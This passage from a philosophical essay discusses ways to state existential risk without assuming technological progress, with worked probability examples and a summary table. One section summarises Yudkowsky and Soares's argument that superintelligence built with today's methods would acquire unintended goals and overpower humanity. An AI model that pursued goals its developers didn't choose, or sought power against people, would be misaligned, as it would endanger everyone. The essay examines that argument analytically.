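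Anders could fairly answer that he was trying to rouse people, not to write an energy policy. Jonas has less of an excuse, because he addressed his imperative to public policy. But he also called knowledge "a prime duty" and wanted it to match the scale of our actions as far as possible, so someone who accepts his ethics has a reason to want the probabilities he didn't supply.

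## How can existential risk be stated without a narrative of progress?

Anders, Jonas and Dupuy feared catastrophe without admiring technology, but none of them offered a way to compare dangers. Researchers who want to compare them can still avoid much of the progress narrative by changing what they count as a catastrophe or what they try to estimate. They then have to give up some familiar conclusions that depended on the assumptions they removed.

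### Separating the risks from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp want to divide the field into four subjects. Two are largely scientific and deal with the causes of global catastrophes and of human extinction. The other two, *extinction ethics* and *existential ethics*, are largely philosophical. Extinction ethics is about whether extinction would be bad, and why. Existential ethics is about which forms of society are better than others, including whether a society without further technological progress would waste humanity's potential.

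Under this plan, an epidemiologist can estimate the chance that a virus will kill everyone without deciding whether humanity should settle other planets. A reader who finds transhumanism repellent can use the same estimate. Ord would have to split his figure of one in six into a risk of extinction and a risk of losing our potential in some other way, so journalists would be less likely to confuse the two.

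Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, avoid the term "existential risk". They point out that deciding which outcomes are about as bad as extinction requires a value judgement. They write instead about extinction, the collapse of societies worldwide and global catastrophe, for which they suggest a rough threshold of 10% of the world's population dying. That threshold is also a choice. It includes a catastrophe that kills 800 million people but excludes one that kills 700 million, and it leaves out any loss of freedom that kills nobody. But it is neutral between views about technology.

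Scientists who accept the separation can no longer say, as part of their science, that stagnation or tyranny belongs in the same category as extinction. They also can't say how much effort a risk deserves, such as whether lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a trillion dollars. Cremer and Kemp accept this and say that some debate about existential ethics will be needed to keep protective measures in proportion. The predictive assumption also remains, because the risk from a virus that nobody can make yet depends on whether somebody will learn to make it.

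### Letting the public choose

Someone still has to make the value judgements. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss which futures people prefer and which risks are worth taking, and they want the field's policy recommendations to wait until ordinary citizens approve them.

They argue that this would make decisions better as well as fairer. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose model shows that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a more uniform group whose members are individually more able. But everyone in that model has the same goal. The model gives us good reason to ask many kinds of people how a pandemic might spread, but it doesn't show that a diverse group will find the right answer when its members disagree about what is worth having.

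Cremer and Kemp also argue that voters can stop dangerous policies. People who might die in a catastrophe have a strong reason to prevent it, and Cremer and Kemp think it extremely unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion lives for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future. That seems right, but it is less clear how well the public would protect future generations, who can't vote. Voters can also be cautious about the wrong things, as when they close nuclear reactors and burn coal instead.

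An assembly might still endorse progress if its members decide they want much longer lives and cities on Mars. They would then have chosen the evaluative assumption openly, after hearing the objections, rather than having it built into a definition. Cremer and Kemp admit that we know little about what people would choose. They cite some early surveys about extinction and future people, but the answers depend on the context and on how researchers frame the questions.

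### Hazards and the societies they hit

Climate and disaster researchers rarely treat a risk as a property of the hazard alone, since the same earthquake can kill thousands in one city and hardly anyone in another. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this idea to threats to humanity with the formula

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to consider responses too, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, because responses to a danger can themselves cause harm. According to *What could go wrong?*, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction took a similar approach in a 2023 report, looking for hazards that could combine with vulnerabilities and exposures and escalate into a global or existential catastrophe.

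An engineered pandemic shows what each part of the model covers.

- **Hazard:** Somebody modifies a virus so that it spreads easily and often kills, and it then escapes or someone releases it. Most of the forecasting about biotechnology belongs here, because the hazard depends on how many people can make such a virus.
- **Exposure:** The virus can infect only the people it reaches. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that the number of air passengers doubled from two billion a year to four billion between 2000 and 2019, so a local outbreak can become a global one more easily than before.
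- **Vulnerability:** Nobody is immune, hospitals have no spare beds, and food runs short when too many drivers are ill. Liu and colleagues add that people who distrust their governments may ignore good advice.
- **Response:** Quarantines and vaccines can save lives, but governments may also panic and ban food exports, which usually pushes prices up further. Some may use the emergency to take powers that they never give back.

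Suppose that each infected person infects 1.8 others. Starting from a single case, the tenth round of infection produces about 357 new cases. If cleaner indoor air and prompt quarantine cut the rate to 0.9, the expected number in that round is about a third of a case, and the outbreak dies out. This calculation is the same whether the virus came from a laboratory or a bat, and it requires no forecast about biotechnology. People who disagree about the future of technology can therefore agree on much of what would make us safer now.

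The example also shows that we shouldn't take the multiplication too literally, since halving the rate of infection did far more than halve the damage. The formula works better as a checklist than as a way to calculate a probability, and it gives little help in choosing whether to spend money on pandemics or nuclear war. Liu and colleagues also accept that the other factors hardly matter for a few hazards. Good hospitals wouldn't help, for example, if a physics experiment made this part of space uninhabitable.

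They keep technological progress in the definition, though. They broadly accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid, and describe the aim as lowering the probability of human extinction or "significant technological curtailment". A reader who doesn't mind technological curtailment can define the outcome as extinction alone or as a number of deaths, since nothing else in the model depends on that choice.

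Liu and colleagues also warn against expecting technology to save us. Faster vaccine production is well worth having, but politicians may adopt it as an easy solution and neglect the hospitals and international institutions that a pandemic would also test.

### Different disasters, same weaknesses

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, sort disasters by which critical system breaks down, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic that starts with a laboratory leak, the critical system is the human body, and the virus spreads by copying itself and travelling through airports. Prevention might fail because of a careless technician, an understaffed laboratory and a government that never sent inspectors. A natural pandemic might spread the same way but start because nobody was monitoring farm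 animals, so preventing it would take different measures.

Their method groups disasters with very different causes. An asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help whether the cause was natural or technological. Research into such food production therefore looks more valuable than it would to someone who considered only asteroids.

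Avin and colleagues define a critical system by its importance to humanity's ability "to survive in its current form". That phrase doesn't presuppose progress, but it might lead researchers to protect the present order for its own sake. Mitchell and Chaudhury object to this in other writing about the end of the world. Arnscheidt and colleagues answer the objection well. They say that most people now depend on the present global system for food and other necessities, and that its sudden failure would kill a vast number of them, but they don't mean that the system is desirable.

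### When useful technologies make us fragile

Manheim goes further in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come. In Bostrom's urn, the danger comes from drawing a black ball, but Manheim thinks an accumulation of white and grey balls could also ruin us, because each new technology can make us depend on more things that might fail.

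His basic model is a system that stops whenever any of its N parts stops. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the farm had about a 3% chance of stopping. A modern farm may rely on satellites, computer chips, remote servers and the companies that supply them. If it needs 100 such parts, each with the same 1% chance of failing, its chance of stopping is about 63%.

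Complexity alone doesn't cause the problem. If each of the 100 parts had a backup that failed independently, the chance of failure would fall to about 1%. But engineers often leave out backups to save money, or use backups that would fail for the same reason as the original. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car companies discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Arnscheidt and colleagues repeat a thought experiment in which someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

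Manheim doesn't expect companies to solve this by themselves. A company can't lose more than it has, even if its failure would do much more damage to everyone else, so it will spend too little on preventing that failure.

The hypothesis depends on several conditions that might not hold. People must keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one essential system, such as farming or transport. Resources must not become so plentiful that everyone can keep backups, and hidden weaknesses must remain hard to find. For a collapse, failures must also spread or happen together, and people must be unable to return to simpler methods. Manheim gives evidence that each of these conditions is plausible, but not that all of them will hold indefinitely. His argument also gives more reason to expect collapse than extinction, since some people might survive by farming with hand tools.

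The hypothesis still includes continued technological advance, but as a condition and as the source of the problem. Manheim mentions humanity's "cosmic endowment", Bostrom's phrase for the resources we might one day use across the universe, but the argument about fragility doesn't depend on it. The argument is also relevant to someone who wants technology to stop where it is. Stopping might prevent our dependence from growing, but we would still depend on the systems we already have, so remaining safely at that level would require plenty of backups.

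### If someone builds it

Another way to avoid forecasting technological progress is to estimate how dangerous a technology would be if people built it. Let B mean that they build it and C that a catastrophe happens. P(C|B) is then the probability of a catastrophe given that they build it, and the total risk is

P(C) = P(B) × P(C|B) + P(not B) × P(C|not B).

Suppose that the risk is 10% if people build the technology and 1% if they don't. If there is a 90% chance that they will build it, the total risk is

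0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%.

Suppose existential risk is 1% if a technology is never built and 10% if it is. If there is a 30% chance that it will be built, the total risk is 3.7%. A different chance would change the total, but building the technology would still add nine percentage points to the risk. Two people can agree on that number even if one thinks the technology is inevitable and the other thinks it will never arrive.

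The forecast still matters for some decisions. Suppose safety research could halve the risk from the technology if it is built, from 10% to 5%. This would lower the total risk by 4.5 percentage points if the chance of building is 90%, but by only 1.5 points if it is 30%. A treaty that lowers the chance of building by ten points would reduce the total risk by 0.9 points whether that chance falls from 90% to 80% or from 30% to 20%. So people who expect the technology to arrive have more reason than others to fund safety research, but the same reason to value each point by which a treaty lowers the chance of building. They may still doubt that the treaty would work.

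The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their case as a conditional. They argue that if any group builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In the notation above, they think P(C|B) is close to 100%. They wrote the book to persuade governments to stop AI companies from building superintelligence, so they can't think it's inevitable. A reader could accept their conditional and still think superintelligence is centuries away.

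The conditional does make assumptions about capability. A large advance is already part of the "if", so nobody has to predict that it will happen. But for everyone to die, a superintelligence must be able to turn its intelligence into enough physical power to defeat humanity. That requires effective weapons or methods that we haven't discovered or couldn't stop. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that current training methods tend to produce goals that the developers didn't choose. Because the conditional is limited to something like today's understanding, a great advance in safety research might make it irrelevant.

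People can dispute all of this. Torres, for example, doubts that AGI has any realistic way to kill everyone. But the dispute is about engineering and which technologies are possible, and it doesn't depend on whether history has a direction or whether a high-technology future would be good.

A conditional can't show that a danger is urgent. If nobody could build a superintelligence for another 500 years, Yudkowsky and Soares might be right and governments could still reasonably deal with other things first. To compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, we also need to know how likely people are to build superintelligence. If superintelligence were impossible, P(C|B) wouldn't have a value under the usual definition, which divides by P(B). So the conditional presupposes that superintelligence might be built, but not that it will be.

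The formula can also make a harmless technology look dangerous. Suppose that the world is equally likely to become tense or calm. In a tense world, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and there is a 90% chance that states will build a certain weapon. In a calm world, the risk is 1% and there is a 10% chance that they will build it. The weapon itself has no effect on the risk. The formula then gives a 9.1% risk if states build the weapon and 1.9% if they don't, so the weapon appears to add more than seven percentage points, although it adds nothing. To find out how building a technology affects the risk, forecasters have to compare worlds that are otherwise alike.

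### Keeping our options open

Some threats are hard to describe without saying what kind of future we want. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom tries to reduce this difficulty by arguing that we may be confused about what is valuable and should therefore keep our options open.

He thinks this means aiming for a state in which we have:

- far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement;
- a far greater ability to solve problems of global coordination;
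- far greater technological capabilities and physical resources;
- values that haven't been corrupted along the way.

The aim of greater technological capability reintroduces the idea of progress. Bostrom includes this aim because greater capability would give humanity more options. He says that we ultimately need more technology and calls the present human condition a transitional state, though he doesn't claim that we should pursue greater capability as fast as possible.

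We could try dropping that aim and requiring only that people remain free to develop new technology later. A peaceful society whose technology had stopped advancing would then meet the requirement as long as each generation could reconsider, but a regime that made further research impossible forever would not. This seems better than Bostrom's original classification, which counts both as permanent stagnation if technology never advances again.

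One objection is that humanity can lose its options while it waits. An asteroid might hit the Earth while people are still thinking, and the sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable. But Bostrom himself says that even a delay of several million years is "brief" compared with the time available, so humanity would lose very little of the future he hopes for if it survives the wait. If weapons and laboratories make the present dangerous, waiting would put much more of that future at risk, and people would first have to reduce those dangers.

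The revised version allows new technology, which addresses another worry, that wisdom is useless without the power to act on it. If a very wise society decided that it ought to cure a disease but didn't know how, it could do the research. People would develop technology when they had a good reason to, instead of assuming they should want greater capability before they know what it is for.

Bostrom's aim of "far greater intelligence" might also need a milder reading. If it can be achieved only by redesigning the brain or consulting superintelligent machines, it still depends on technological progress. Better education and institutions might improve people's judgement without either, though probably by less. The revised version still assumes that people can become wiser and that this would be good. This is a belief in progress as a goal, in Allen's sense, but not a belief that technology is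 the way to reach it.

Leaving out greater capability also has an advantage, because having more options isn't always better. Suppose a new power has a value of 10 if people use it well and −100 if they misuse it. If the chance of misuse is 5%, the power's expected value is 4.5. At 10% it is −1, and we would be better off without the power. The break-even chance of misuse is one in eleven. So people who doubt that humanity is very wise have a reason to put off some options, even if they think wiser descendants should have them.

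Under this version, the catastrophe would be losing the ability to decide whether technology should advance, and technology never advancing would no longer count as one.

### Outcomes that nearly everyone rejects

Cremer and Kemp suggest, in a footnote, that it may be easier to begin with the dystopias we should avoid according to most theories of value than to agree on humanity's potential. Bostrom gives an example that he thinks people would generally agree on, in which a small population lives miserably in a ruined ecosystem without using its great technological powers. The unused technology makes the situation more absurd, but the misery alone would be enough to make it a dystopia to avoid.

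A nuclear war that killed everyone would also belong on the list. Extinction in itself is harder to include. Finneron-Burns sees nothing wrong with it if everybody happily decides not to have children, and Bostrom mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Jonas would object even to a peaceful extinction. The list therefore has to include how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself.

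The list of outcomes that people with different values would reject can include a lasting tyranny that makes nearly everyone miserable, but it may have to leave out one that keeps its subjects happy. If people are miserable and nobody can escape, utilitarians will object to the suffering and liberals to the coercion. But Bostrom suggests that a regime might use surveillance and mind-altering drugs to make its overthrow impossible. If the drugs also kept everyone happy, people who care only about happiness might have little to complain about, while those who care about freedom might find this tyranny worse than the miserable one. Some people would also welcome a permanent world government if it enforced their own religion.

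Peaceful stagnation doesn't count as an existential catastrophe if the term requires an objection shared across many value systems. Transhumanists and many total utilitarians would consider it an enormous loss, but most people who put justice, tradition or present well-being first would not. Cremer and Kemp quote Ord's warning about "desired dystopias", including one in which a corrupt ideology leads people to "completely renounce further technological progress". People with many different values would object to rulers manipulating a society into this, but they would have no common objection if the society gave up further progress after a fair discussion.

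The meaning of "most" is also unclear. If we count theories, the result depends on how we divide them, since utilitarianism might be one theory or five. Counting people would give large religions much more influence than small ones. Requiring everybody to agree might leave the list empty, since a few pessimists would welcome even a violent extinction.

Agreement can be mistaken too. Bostrom imagines a genie that offers humanity any future it wants, and points out that we might all agree on a bad one. If European philosophers had drawn up the list in 1700, they might well have left out a permanent slave society. Researchers would need to revise the list as moral views changed, which is another reason to value the ability to reconsider.

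Even a perfect list of outcomes to avoid isn't enough to decide what to do when avoiding one makes another more likely, because we also need to know how bad each one is. Suppose worldwide surveillance would lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%. Someone who thinks extinction is three times as bad as tyranny should accept the surveillance, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should refuse it.

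### What each restatement still assumes

The table shows whether each approach still needs the four assumptions about progress.

| Approach | Predictive: technology will keep advancing | Evaluative: its advance is good | Definitional: the concept refers to its advance | Historical: history is heading towards high technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating risks from ethics | Yes, for risks from future technologies | No, though the public might choose it | No | No |
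| Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response | Only for future hazards | No | No, if the outcome is extinction or a number of deaths, but Liu and colleagues keep it | No |
| Manheim's fragile world | Only as a condition | No | No, if the outcome is collapse | No |
| Conditional risk | Not for the conditional, but yes for the total risk | No | No, if the outcome is extinction | No |
| Bostrom's option value | No | Yes, as a long-term aim | Yes, because greater capability is part of the goal | Partly, because the present is a transitional state |
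| Option value without greater capability | No | No, though greater wisdom has to be good | No | No |
| Outcomes that most value systems reject | Not to make the list, but yes to estimate some of the risks | No | No | No |
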